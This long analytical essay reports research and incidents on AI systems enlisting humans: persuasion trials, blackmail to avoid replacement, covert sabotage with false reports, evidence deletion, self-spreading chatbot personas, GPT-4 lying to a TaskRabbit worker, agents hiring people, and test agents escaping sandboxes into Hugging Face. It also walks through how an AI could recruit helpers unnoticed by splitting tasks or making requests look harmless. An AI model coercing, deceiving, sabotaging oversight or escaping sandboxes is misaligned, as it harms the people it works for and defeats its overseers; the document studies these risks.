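Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a situation closer to a chatbot secretly influencing its users. They built an assistant, which 3,160 American voters used for a month. For the next eight weeks, it argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other users had the ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

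The researchers treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a hypothetical vote. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved the vote by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

The main difference was exposure to the arguments. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered a mention of basic income, even after the researchers added features to the app to encourage talk about the economy. Those who saw the arguments usually got a brief remark in a conversation about something else, and the effect on them was still small. Participants also rated the altered assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A more forceful assistant might persuade more people, but more of them would notice the attempt to persuade them.

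### From opinions to actions

An AI looking for help needs people to act, and people who change their answers in a survey might not act on their new views. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking with a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a neutral conversation.

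Factual arguments about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Letting the model combine several approaches, such as emotional appeals and helping people plan when to act, increased signing by 23.7 points. The models mostly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the petition, but mostly got signatures from people who did. An AI that needs people to act might therefore have more success finding those who already agree with it than trying to convert opponents.

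The earlier comparison with professional canvassers also included a test in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Models can therefore persuade people to act as well as to agree, but the actions in these trials were small favours for respectable causes. The trials do not show how many people would risk their jobs or break the law because a model asked them to.

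### Blackmail in a fictional company

A threat can make someone comply without persuading them. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (Lynch et al., June 2025) tested whether models would use threats to avoid being replaced. In the set-up described in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025), a model working at a fictional company learned from the company's emails that it was about to be replaced and that the person behind the decision was having an affair. In one message quoted by VentureBeat, the model threatened to tell colleagues and the board about the affair, then wrote, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

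The researchers tested 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, most models would cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die.

Anthropic deliberately left the models little choice except to fail or do harm, and it warned that real workplaces usually offer other options. The 96% rate therefore does not predict how often the model would blackmail people in real disputes. The experiment also did not test whether blackmail would work, because no real person received the threats. A real executive might confess, call the police or switch the system off. The model had material for blackmail only because the company in the scenario had given it access to private emails.

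Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that later Claude models do much better on the original blackmail tests. Improvement on a famous test may not carry over to situations that nobody has thought to test, so they looked for new failures in more recent models.

In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research assistant at an AI company and objected to an experiment that would alter another model's ability to report on itself. After its manager overruled it, Gemini secretly overwrote the files needed for the experiment with zeros, then reported that the run had finished normally. It admitted this only when the manager asked directly whether anything had changed.

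Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did so once in 20, and the ten other models never did in a combined 200 runs. Many of those ten still changed or blocked the experiment without permission, but they told the team. The researchers had searched for situations that would cause trouble, partly by trying them on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these figures are not a fair ranking of the models. Gemini said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It sabotaged the work at about the same rate in the other eight, although a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

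At least one case happened outside a simulation. Lynch and colleagues report that a volunteer who maintained a widely used software library rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The incident shows that an agent may try to coerce someone without researchers arranging the situation, though one case is not enough to estimate how common such behaviour is.

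Training models simply to obey would create a different problem. Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, simulated a company whose chief executive had injured a whistleblower and wanted the monitoring agent to delete the victim's messages, including a call for help. Of 16 models, 12 deleted evidence in at least half of their ten runs, and the other four never did. The models that complied would be useful to a person trying to seize power, even though they were not pursuing power of their own.

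### Swaying a vote and finding one helper

Persuasive ability that is too weak to win most elections can still be enough to find an accomplice. Suppose ten million people are voting yes or no on a proposal, and three million of them use a chatbot that quietly argues for yes. If half of those users would otherwise vote no, the 1-point effect that Velez and colleagues estimated would switch 15,000 of those 1.5 million votes. Each switch adds a yes and removes a no, so the margin would move by 30,000 votes, or 0.3% of all votes cast.

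That would matter only in a very close vote. The true effect could be zero, or as high as 3.7 points, which would move the gap by 1.1% of the votes. Open persuasion has a much larger effect, 21 points, but the chatbot would need full conversations with about 71,000 opponents to win over the same 15,000 people. It would also have to reach them shortly before the vote, and the other side could run a chatbot of its own.

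Finding one helper is a different calculation. If each person has a probability *p* of agreeing, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* people agrees is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Even a tiny *p* can be enough if *N* is large:

| Share of people who would agree | Chance of finding one among 100,000 | Among 1 million | Among 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 10% | 63% |
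| 1 in 1 million | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Such rare successes barely change an average. If one person in a million went from complete refusal to complete agreement and nobody else moved, the average on a 100-point scale would rise by 0.0001 points, too little for any opinion trial to detect. Even if researchers had asked all 76,977 people in the 2025 trials for serious help and every one had refused, the true share of people willing to help could still be as high as about 1 in 26,000, or 39 per million, by the usual 95% standard.

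The AI would only have to find people willing to help and ask them, without first converting them to its aim. Some might already share that aim, some might want the money, and others might be attached to a chatbot's persona.

But an AI that asked a million people for help would probably be found out. If one person in a million would help and one in a thousand would report the request, there would be about 1,000 reports for each helper, and the AI would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the helper before anyone reported it. It could reduce that risk by asking for things that look harmless, such as receiving a parcel or opening an account, so that neither those who helped nor those who refused would see much to report. People's reluctance to make sacrifices or do anything dangerous would then protect them less, because they would not know what they were helping with.

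The AI also loses the advantage of large numbers if it needs a particular kind of person. Perhaps only 500 people can enter a certain laboratory or approve a transfer of a model's weights. If one person in a million would help, the chance that at least one of those 500 would is about 1 in 2,000. The AI would then have to be very persuasive with a few specific people, perhaps over months, and none of these trials tested that.

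## People who spread a chatbot's persona

In the spring of 2025, some ChatGPT users announced on Reddit that their chatbot had woken up, and posted prompts that other people could use to wake theirs. Adele Lopez described many such cases in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, and named the characters "spiral personas" after a symbol that recurred in their writing. These users spent hours keeping a persona going, although nobody had paid or threatened them.

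### What happened in 2025

Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a few over the next months and a sudden rise at the start of April. Most began with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, so the model's release alone cannot explain the timing. Lopez mainly suspects an update of 27 March. Users often said that a change on 10 April, which let ChatGPT draw on past chats, had also contributed. The rise had already begun by the end of April, when OpenAI released the version that many people blamed, which it later withdrew because it flattered users so heavily.

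In a typical case, a user had long conversations with GPT-4o and then reported that it had "awakened". Some users had started with a *seed*, a short prompt written to bring out such a persona. Around May, the user introduced the persona on Reddit, usually with a few lines of their own above a long manifesto by the chatbot. The pair now called themselves a "dyad", and the relationship often became romantic.

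Users then took up a project. Some posted more seeds or made *spores*, files that describe a persona in enough detail to recreate it in a new chat or in another company's model. Others founded forums, campaigned for AI rights or published manifestos, often hoping that developers would train future models on them. By July the chatbot was writing nearly everything on some accounts, and users were pasting messages back and forth so that two personas could talk. In one exchange the personas switched to base64, an encoding that looks like gibberish to most people, and the users apparently kept delivering messages they could not read. Lopez decoded the messages and was relieved to find commitments to preserve life and avoid violence.

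The activity died down in August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, although new cases kept appearing. Lopez ordered the phases this way partly to make the story easier to follow, and real cases varied a lot.

Lopez read hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts by hand, and avoided AI in case it distorted the results. A search like this can show that a pattern exists but not how common it is, because it misses people who kept their persona private or who tried a seed and got bored. Lopez also lists likely risk factors, including heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness, brain injury and an interest in mysticism. Without a comparison group, we cannot tell whether these made people vulnerable or are just common among people who join forums about conscious AI. Lopez also saw few complete transcripts, so it is often unclear whether the user or the chatbot first brought up awakening.

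### Inside the conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some logs came through the Human Line Project, a support group whose founder began by messaging people on Reddit, according to Michigan Public (2026). Some of these users exchanged tens of thousands of messages over several months, whereas the persuasion trials tested conversations of a few minutes. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats, though the researchers could not identify the model nine users had talked to.

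The logs contain 391,562 messages, so the researchers had a model label them. The chatbots claimed or implied they were sentient in 21% of their messages and attributed great significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%. These rates are approximate because the model's labels matched the researchers' majority judgement 78% of the time.

Like the users Lopez described, some of these people wrote texts to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next, and many feared that its developer would erase it. One user kept pasting a ritual message into new chats and revising it, and the chatbot replied, "You built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding." Another came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against conscious AIs and wrote about killing its employees. That user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The researchers looked for people who had been harmed, so their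 sample cannot be used to estimate how often long chats lead to harm.

For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, a Stanford-led team (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) interviewed nine people who said they had lost touch with reality during heavy chatbot use. Many had started with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or an ambitious joint project. The chatbot's steady approval led some to treat it as an intellectual authority, and several came to believe it was alive. Some contacted outsiders about their discoveries or tried to patent them, and participants described losing sleep, money and relationships.

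The team's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), quotes one participant who accused the chatbot of "planting seeds of grandiosity". Another participant refused to give up chatbots because "I'm too productive with them." The team had interviewed 15 people by April 2026. It recruited the first nine from an online community for people who had been through a spiral, which people still happy with their persona would be unlikely to join.

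### How a text can spread without a plan

Seeds, the prompts that elicit a persona, can spread like chain letters, which have no aims but give readers a reason to copy them. A user posts a seed, some readers try it, and the model produces a convincing persona for some of them. Some of those people then post the seed themselves.

Suppose 1,000 people read a post, 1% of them try the seed, it works for half of those, and a fifth of the people for whom it works repost it. On average, each poster then produces one new poster:

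1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1

The "half" is roughly Lopez's own success rate with a few seeds, and the other figures are only illustrative. If each poster produced 1.2 new posters, the newest group would be about six times as large after ten rounds, while at 0.8 it would shrink by about 90%. A model update that made the persona appear less often could therefore end a wave even if readers were as interested as before.

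Users also change seeds as they copy them. Versions that include a request to share them will tend to be copied more often. After enough rounds of copying, the texts still circulating may look designed to spread, even if everyone who shared them only wanted to show other people something they found moving.

*Persona Parasitology* (2026) argues that the pattern of text is what reproduces, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A gentle and sincere persona could still come from a harmful pattern, since its gentleness may be why people copy the text.

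### Selection, flattery or a will to continue

Selection can explain why some seeds spread, but not why a model would produce such a persona. One likely reason is that chatbots learn to please people during training. Developers train them partly on people's ratings, and people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. A chatbot trained this way may tell a user who hopes it is alive that it is.

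The chat logs fit this explanation. The chatbot was 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience within its next three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, and 2.3 times as likely after a user treated it as a person. Lopez also found a few personas that opposed the spiral ideas, and they seemed to be mirroring users who opposed them too.

A more worrying explanation is that the persona is trying to keep itself going. Lopez thinks many cases look deliberate, because people with very different interests posted much the same things, and the chatbot often seems to have suggested moving the persona to another company's model. In the worst version of this explanation, personas are preparing for a later takeover by gathering followers and getting their plans into future training data. Lopez thinks it more likely that most of the harm is unplanned and that the personas are typically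 not malicious.

*On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) points out that the similarity between cases is weak evidence of intent, because the models had learned from much the same text and users were sharing seeds with one another. Lopez was struck that many personas used the word "ache" for their lack of memory between chats. The critique suggests asking models from before the boom neutral questions about the gap between chats, and training two otherwise identical models, one with the spiral texts of 2025 and one without. If a model that had never seen those texts used the word, copying could not explain it, though the model still might not feel anything.

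Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, ran an experiment that helps separate the effects of selection from a model's own habits. They had a model write messages meant to spread from one AI agent to another, then revised the best spreaders over many rounds. The surviving messages were full of talk about consciousness and persistence, much like the spiral personas. These themes appeared in 99% of the evolved messages, but also in 96% of fresh drafts that had gone through no selection, so most of the style came from the model that wrote them. The style did help somewhat, since messages without it spread less well on average.

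That experiment involved no human users. With people, researchers could look for a different sign of each explanation:

- If selection is at work, a dated archive of seeds should show later versions spreading better and asking more often to be shared.
- If the model is trying to please, the persona should drop its project when the user loses interest or disapproves.
- If the persona pursues its own continuation, it should keep pressing to be copied even when this annoys the user, including in new accounts where nobody has used a seed.

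Selection and flattery can explain most of what Lopez found. The base64 exchange is harder to explain this way, because the personas were no longer writing anything their users could enjoy. But the models may have been acting out a familiar scene from fiction, in which two AIs talk in secret.

### What parasite biology predicts

How harmful a parasite becomes depends partly on how it spreads, because one that kills its host too quickly may die with it. *Persona Parasitology* applies this idea to chatbots. A persona in a long private relationship can last only if the user stays well enough to keep coming back. If a persona spreads through public posts, the user has to function only long enough to post, and a dramatic breakdown might even attract attention. A manifesto written to end up in training data no longer depends on the user once it is online. By this reasoning, private companions should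 become milder over time, while personas that get people to post a lot should do more harm.

| Prediction | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Distinct strains develop for different routes, and are visible by late 2026 | No clear sign; in 2025 the same dyad might use private chats, Reddit and manifestos together |
| Behaviour that helps a persona survive stays the same, while its symbols change | Mixed; in one experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a message kept its theme of continuity but lost its case for AI rights |
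| Within months, texts evolve to get around defences | Not in those experiments, where a short warning protected agents even from messages evolved to overcome it |
| Cases divide into very mild and very severe | Unknown, because the chat logs and interviews come from people who reported harm |

The worst cases in the chat logs happened in long private relationships, where personas should be milder if the theory is right. This counts somewhat against the theory but does not refute it, because the researchers selected for harmful cases.

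When messages passed only between AIs in the experiments, harmful ones spread less well than harmless ones, partly because some models refused to pass them on. Biology also gives little reason to expect this result, and *Persona Parasitology* reasons that nothing would select against harm to humans when only AIs pass the messages on. Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts at this kind of spread but no great success.

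*Persona Parasitology* acknowledges that its analogy has limits. One is that developers can reshape the environment in which these texts evolve. That limit has mattered most so far, because the clearest drop in activity came when a company replaced a product. The analogy usefully directs attention to the text instead of the persona's apparent character, but it has not yet predicted much of what has happened.

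### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, but protests led it to restore the model for paying users within days. According to OpenAI (2026), some of these users needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's style. By January 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it daily (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February but kept it available to outside developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

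In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% mentioned its style, 29% appealed to users' rights, and 28% said nothing else could replace it (a post could count under two reasons). A smaller study of 1,482 posts, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), found signs of emotional attachment in 27% and of practical dependence in 13%.

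The campaign to save GPT-4o continued after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). In late February, more than 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes. In July, a coalition asked the company to publish the model's weights, or at least to promise not to delete them. By October, the main petition had 23,930 signatures, while a separate petition to release the weights had 472. OpenAI had not replied. The company is due to end developers' access on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

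Of these demands, publishing the weights would matter most for control, because OpenAI could then no longer switch the model off everywhere. The campaign did not come close to achieving this, but it kept the model in ChatGPT for paying users for about six more months.

Lopez wonders whether GPT-4o's return was just luck, and warns that future models will know the tactic works. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who sees the attachment itself as a safety concern, because a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. This could happen without the model intending it. Users also mourned GPT-5.6 when OpenAI set its retirement date in November 2026, as Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*. A campaign to save a model doesn't show that the model organised it, since fans also campaign to save cancelled television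 series.

### Hosts, authors or players

A commenter on Lopez's post, nostalgebraist, made one of the strongest criticisms of the parasite analogy. People who post a chatbot's messages because they believe a conscious being needs their help may be misguided, nostalgebraist argued, but they are acting out of ordinary altruism. An account of Christianity that described how the Bible gets copied but ignored what Christians believe would make churchgoers look infected too.

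Lopez replied that good motives do not settle the matter, since an ant infected by a parasitic fungus might feel happy about it. Lopez also thought the chatbots had given many users an inflated sense of importance. Other commenters thought the chatbots had more likely reinforced grand ideas the users already had. When nostalgebraist asked what the users' delusions were, Lopez gave no individual examples, partly to protect people's privacy and partly because many cases were borderline.

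Some users seem to help create what they spread. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* describes the user and the persona as producing a story together that flatters both. Lopez found that users often wanted to bring out an awakening in the chatbot and enjoyed showing it off, and that people who posted manifestos often added modest disclaimers. One of the Stanford interviewees said their project "was basically about bringing forth sentience". Others may only have been role-playing. Moore and colleagues had to revise their labelling method repeatedly to help it distinguish role-play from sincere belief.

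People can also start out playing with a persona and end up believing it. One commenter under Lopez's post had set out to study these personas and condensed one into a short text, or seed, that recreated it in several companies' models. They said they then spent April to late June 2025 in something like a trance, convinced of an impossible theory of physics and hardly needing sleep. This is a single self-report, but it suggests that knowing what a seed does may not protect the person using it.

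If a host is anyone who keeps a persona going, people who post seeds and spores are hosts, whatever they believe and whether or not it harms them. "Parasite" fits fewer cases because it also requires harm. Many people in the chat logs and interviews came to harm, but neither study set out to measure whether they spread a persona. Many #keep4o campaigners were customers who wanted a product back.

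Nobody has shown that any of these people were carrying out an AI's aims. The users who delivered the base64 messages come closest, because they passed them on without knowing whether they contained instructions or small talk. An AI that did have aims could use this willingness to help. It would not need to hide that it was an AI, since many of these people help because they believe they are helping one.

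## People hired by AI agents

An AI agent that needs a person's help can also pay for it. In an early case, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano then ran, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release in March 2023. One task was to get simple jobs done through TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. GPT-4 asked a worker there to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the solution. Humans had prompted much of this. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out later that year that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser, which the model could not do itself. But nobody suggested the lie, as far as the published accounts show. The researchers had told GPT-4 to write out its reasoning,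 and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse.

### How an agent hires someone

In February 2026, Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can do this kind of hiring without a researcher involved. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) explains the process. Suppose a company's agent needs to know whether a shop in Lisbon is still open. Once a developer has connected the agent to the site, it can search for workers by location, skill and hourly rate. It can then message one directly, or post a job, which the site calls a bounty, and choose among the applicants. RentAHuman holds the fee while the worker goes to the shop and takes a photo marked with the time or place. If the agent accepts the photo as proof, it releases the money through the payment company Stripe, in cryptocurrency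 or as credit on the site.

Somebody has to give the agent an account and money to spend. That is usually a company or a developer, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a legal commentary from July 2026. It is harder to tell how much of the hiring the agent does by itself.

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) looked for signs of automation in all 303 publicly visible jobs, which they downloaded on 20 February. Of these, 204 had come through the ordinary website and 99 through the two connections meant for software. One account had posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. The instructions for some jobs were to send results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, which suggests that a program wrote the instructions and nobody checked them.

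Such signs suggest that software posted the jobs, but not necessarily that an AI was making decisions, since a person can write a simple script that posts jobs in bulk. One account, called "Cursor Agent", posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a programmer's code editor and perhaps without the programmer knowing. Another offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body." The poster could have been an agent or a person having fun. Workers had no good way to tell whether a poster was an AI, because the site labelled the poster as human on 300 of the 303 jobs, including all 99 that came through the software connections.

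At least one AI agent famous for hiring people may have had a person behind it. Three people had said publicly that the agent, called Memeothy, hired them through RentAHuman. All three later admitted to a reporter for the German newspaper *Die Zeit* that they had contacted it first and made the arrangements in private messages on X. This account comes from *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), in which the software company Artificial Studio retells the newspaper's investigation.

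### Many sign-ups and little work

Becher reported that RentAHuman had about 146,000 sign-ups within days of its launch and more than 590,000 by March. In early December, the company advertised more than 787,000 profiles on its homepage but did not give the number of completed jobs.

In March, Tani put that number at more than 5,500. Even if each of those jobs went to a different person, fewer than one in 100 of the people listed had found work. Becher counted 11,300 open bounties at the time, or about one for every 50 workers, but the shortage of work was probably worse than that. On the day Mehta and Deshkumar found 303 jobs, the homepage advertised 12,049 bounties, which was exactly the number of places for workers in those jobs. Some of the jobs had places for hundreds of people to do the same thing.

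*Die Zeit*'s investigation casts doubt on both the sign-ups and the completed jobs. According to Artificial Studio, researcher Christopher Helm found in February that anyone could read the site's internal data without a password. He downloaded 500,000 profiles. More than 400,000 were duplicates, and every profile showed zero bookings.

The zero and Tani's 5,500 may not measure the same thing. Helm's data was from February, and the site lets agents book a worker directly as well as post a job, so his figure may have left out posted jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar found some filled places, but their figures are inconsistent and work out at either 0.8% or 2.4% of the 12,049. Some hiring therefore seems to have happened by late February. But a filled place does not prove that anyone finished the work or got paid, and nobody outside the company has confirmed Tani's figure.

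*Man Lets AI Rent His Body*, by Wilkins, reports that the *WIRED* reporter Reece Rogers tried to earn money on the site for two days. He first asked for $20 an hour and then cut his rate to $5, but no agent contacted him. He applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and posting about it, and never heard back. An agent then accepted him for a $110 job delivering flowers to Anthropic. When he hesitated, the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours and wrote to his work email. The job turned out to be a publicity stunt for an AI start-up.

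The reporter's last attempt was putting up flyers for 50 cents each. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, his contact changed the meeting place while he was in a taxi to collect the flyers, which were not ready when he arrived. He earned nothing, and all three jobs were advertising for AI companies. One reporter's two days cannot show what most workers experienced, but they fit the other evidence. Futurism reported that holding up signs in public had become the typical job within a few weeks.

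Some of the site's early income may have come from its workers. In *RentAHuman*, a profile by Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backed the company, Liteplo says the site had recurring revenue of $20,000 a month after two weeks. The only subscription Becher mentions is a verified account for $9.99 a month, and about 2,000 such subscriptions would account for the whole sum. The company has since found other customers. It says it collects data for AI and robotics firms and has helped with an experiment in which an AI manages a laundromat.

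### The suspicious jobs and a simple filter

Mehta and Deshkumar also checked how many of the 303 jobs looked like attempts at abuse. Each of them labelled every job without seeing the other's labels. They agreed on all but 24, which gave an agreement score of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They discussed those 24 and counted a job as harmless if they still disagreed. They then sorted the suspicious jobs into six kinds of abuse, including fake accounts, impersonation, information gathering and paid social media engagement.

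The paper places 35 jobs, or 12% of the sample, in its categories, but counts 51 suspicious jobs, or 17%, when testing a filter. It does not explain the difference. Both shares are lower than the roughly 30% that an earlier study it cites found on Freelancer.com, where people hire people. The definitions may differ, but the comparison gives no reason to think that opening a marketplace to AI agents made suspicious jobs unusually common.

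"Suspicious" also covers some jobs that may have been innocent. One agent asked for someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Another system posted jobs asking people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. The researchers counted both because the same method could serve a harmful plan. That concern is reasonable, but it does not show that either poster had such a plan.

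The researchers then wrote seven simple screening rules, which looked for certain phrases or for unusual combinations of price and number of workers. Together the rules flagged all 51 jobs that the researchers considered suspicious, with one false alarm.

That result probably overstates how well the rules work. The researchers wrote them after reading all 303 jobs, then tested them on the same jobs. They also counted two borderline jobs as suspicious only on a second look, after the rules had flagged them. The researchers acknowledge that a fairer test would use new jobs, preferably from posters who knew about the filter and could reword their requests. Still, the site apparently had no checks, and almost any check would have caught the most blatant jobs.

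### Hired help and split tasks

A hired worker does not have to believe anything about the AI, or even know that the employer is an AI, whereas a persuaded helper has to accept an argument and someone who spreads a persona usually cares about it. In Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, half the jobs drew at least 29 applications, so an agent with money and an ordinary request does not have to search a million people to find one who is willing.

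The worker also doesn't have to know what the job is for. Suppose an agent is planning a surprise party for Maya, a librarian who is about to retire. It splits the work into four jobs and pays $25 for each, the median price on RentAHuman in February.

| Job | What the worker learns |
|---|---|
| Collect a cake and leave it in the kitchen of a community hall | Somebody ordered a cake |
| Hang paper lanterns in the hall | The hall will host some kind of event |
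| Collect a framed photograph of the library from a print shop and leave it at the hall | Somebody likes the library |
| Phone the hall and confirm that it stays open until ten | When the hall closes |

None of the four knows that there will be a party for Maya, that it is a surprise, or that software planned it. The person with the lanterns could not give the secret away even if they met Maya. The agent and whoever asked it to organise the party have the whole plan.

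People could be just as unaware that they were helping with something they would have refused to do. The JURIST commentary warns of this, and some of the recruits in Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon* are in much the same position. Workers' consciences offer little protection, and the seven screening rules would not help much because they check one job at a time. A marketplace would have to compare all the jobs from one account and have some idea of what they could accomplish together.

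Human employers have always been able to divide work this way. An agent can write the instructions and check the results much faster, but splitting a plan into more jobs also gives it more chances to fail. If each worker has a 90% chance of doing the job properly, a four-job plan succeeds 66% of the time and a ten-job plan 35%. The agent could hire a second person for every job, but it would pay twice as much and Maya might receive two cakes. The 90% figure may be too high, and Rogers's wasted trip to collect the flyers suggests that the agent can be unreliable too.

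Hiring people also leaves records. The site may have the worker's name, messages and photographs, and details of the payment. PointGuard AI's *RentAHuman Agentic Marketplace Leak Exposes 187K User Emails* reports that a security researcher found another flaw in RentAHuman's database in March, which exposed Stripe customer numbers and 187,714 email addresses. The leak shows how much an investigator with a warrant might find.

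These records are more likely to identify the workers than the employer. One account in the February sample posted under three different names, and an agent might use a stolen account or cryptocurrency. An investigator would also need a reason to look, but four people who ran ordinary errands would have nothing to report.

Like persuasion, hiring is much less useful if the agent needs one of the few people who can enter a particular laboratory. Those people are unlikely to be on the hiring site and would probably recognise a strange request.

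### Who is responsible

As of late 2026, the law does not treat an AI agent as a person, so a worker cannot sue it for unpaid wages and a prosecutor cannot charge it with a crime. The JURIST commentary, written by an attorney, argues that this leaves unsettled who the worker has a contract with, whether the worker is an employee, and who is responsible if the task is a crime.

Older laws cover part of the first problem. Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, software can form a contract as long as its actions are legally attributable to the person who would be bound. If a company connects its agent to RentAHuman and tells it to hire a photographer, that person is fairly easy to identify. It is less clear who is bound if a coding assistant hires someone without its user's knowledge. It might be the user, the assistant's developer, the account holder or someone else, and the marketplace may disclaim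 responsibility in its terms.

Courts already disagree about the employment status of people who work through apps. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers are workers entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled so much of what they did. In January 2026 an appeals court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers. The commentary argues that an AI agent's exact instructions, which leave the worker little room for judgement, would strengthen the case for classifying its workers as employees.

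Criminal responsibility depends on what people knew. Courts have long treated someone who uses an unwitting courier to commit a crime as the offender, and someone who deliberately uses an agent to arrange a crime is in much the same position. A worker who understands that the job is criminal is also responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent pursuing a lawful goal issues an unlawful instruction that its owner never saw and could not have predicted. Most serious crimes require intent, knowledge or recklessness, so it is possible that nobody would be guilty.

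The victim might still win damages if the owner was careless. A California law, AB 316, has made that somewhat easier since January 2026. It stops people who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves in a civil case by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the claim, including that the defendant's conduct caused the harm.

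All of these rules depend on having a person or company to hold responsible. If an agent had escaped its owners and was paying workers with stolen money, a court could still hold liable anyone whose carelessness let it escape, but it could not order that person to make the agent stop. The marketplace could at least close the agent's account and withhold the payments.

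## Agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

An agent that can break into other people's computers may not need to persuade or hire anyone. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, whose earlier estimates Karnofsky used, work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

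### An impossible test and a shared folder

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent must exploit the flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each in a *sandbox*, a computing environment that should have had no connection to the internet or to other agents. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left out some of the safeguards that its public products have. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

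The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible. Every model OpenAI has tried has failed on the same 198 tasks, or 22% of the total. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

An agent stuck on such a task had little to work with except a store of software packages that all the sandboxes shared. Agents could create folders in this store and read the names of folders others had created, so they could use folder names to pass messages.

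Agents had been leaving each other notes in the store since May, when one asked whether anyone could upload a file it was missing. In late June, they gained administrator control of the store. A security alert on 27 June led OpenAI's staff to find the notes and decide that the test did not have to stop. Heavy traffic from the agents crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the old messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.

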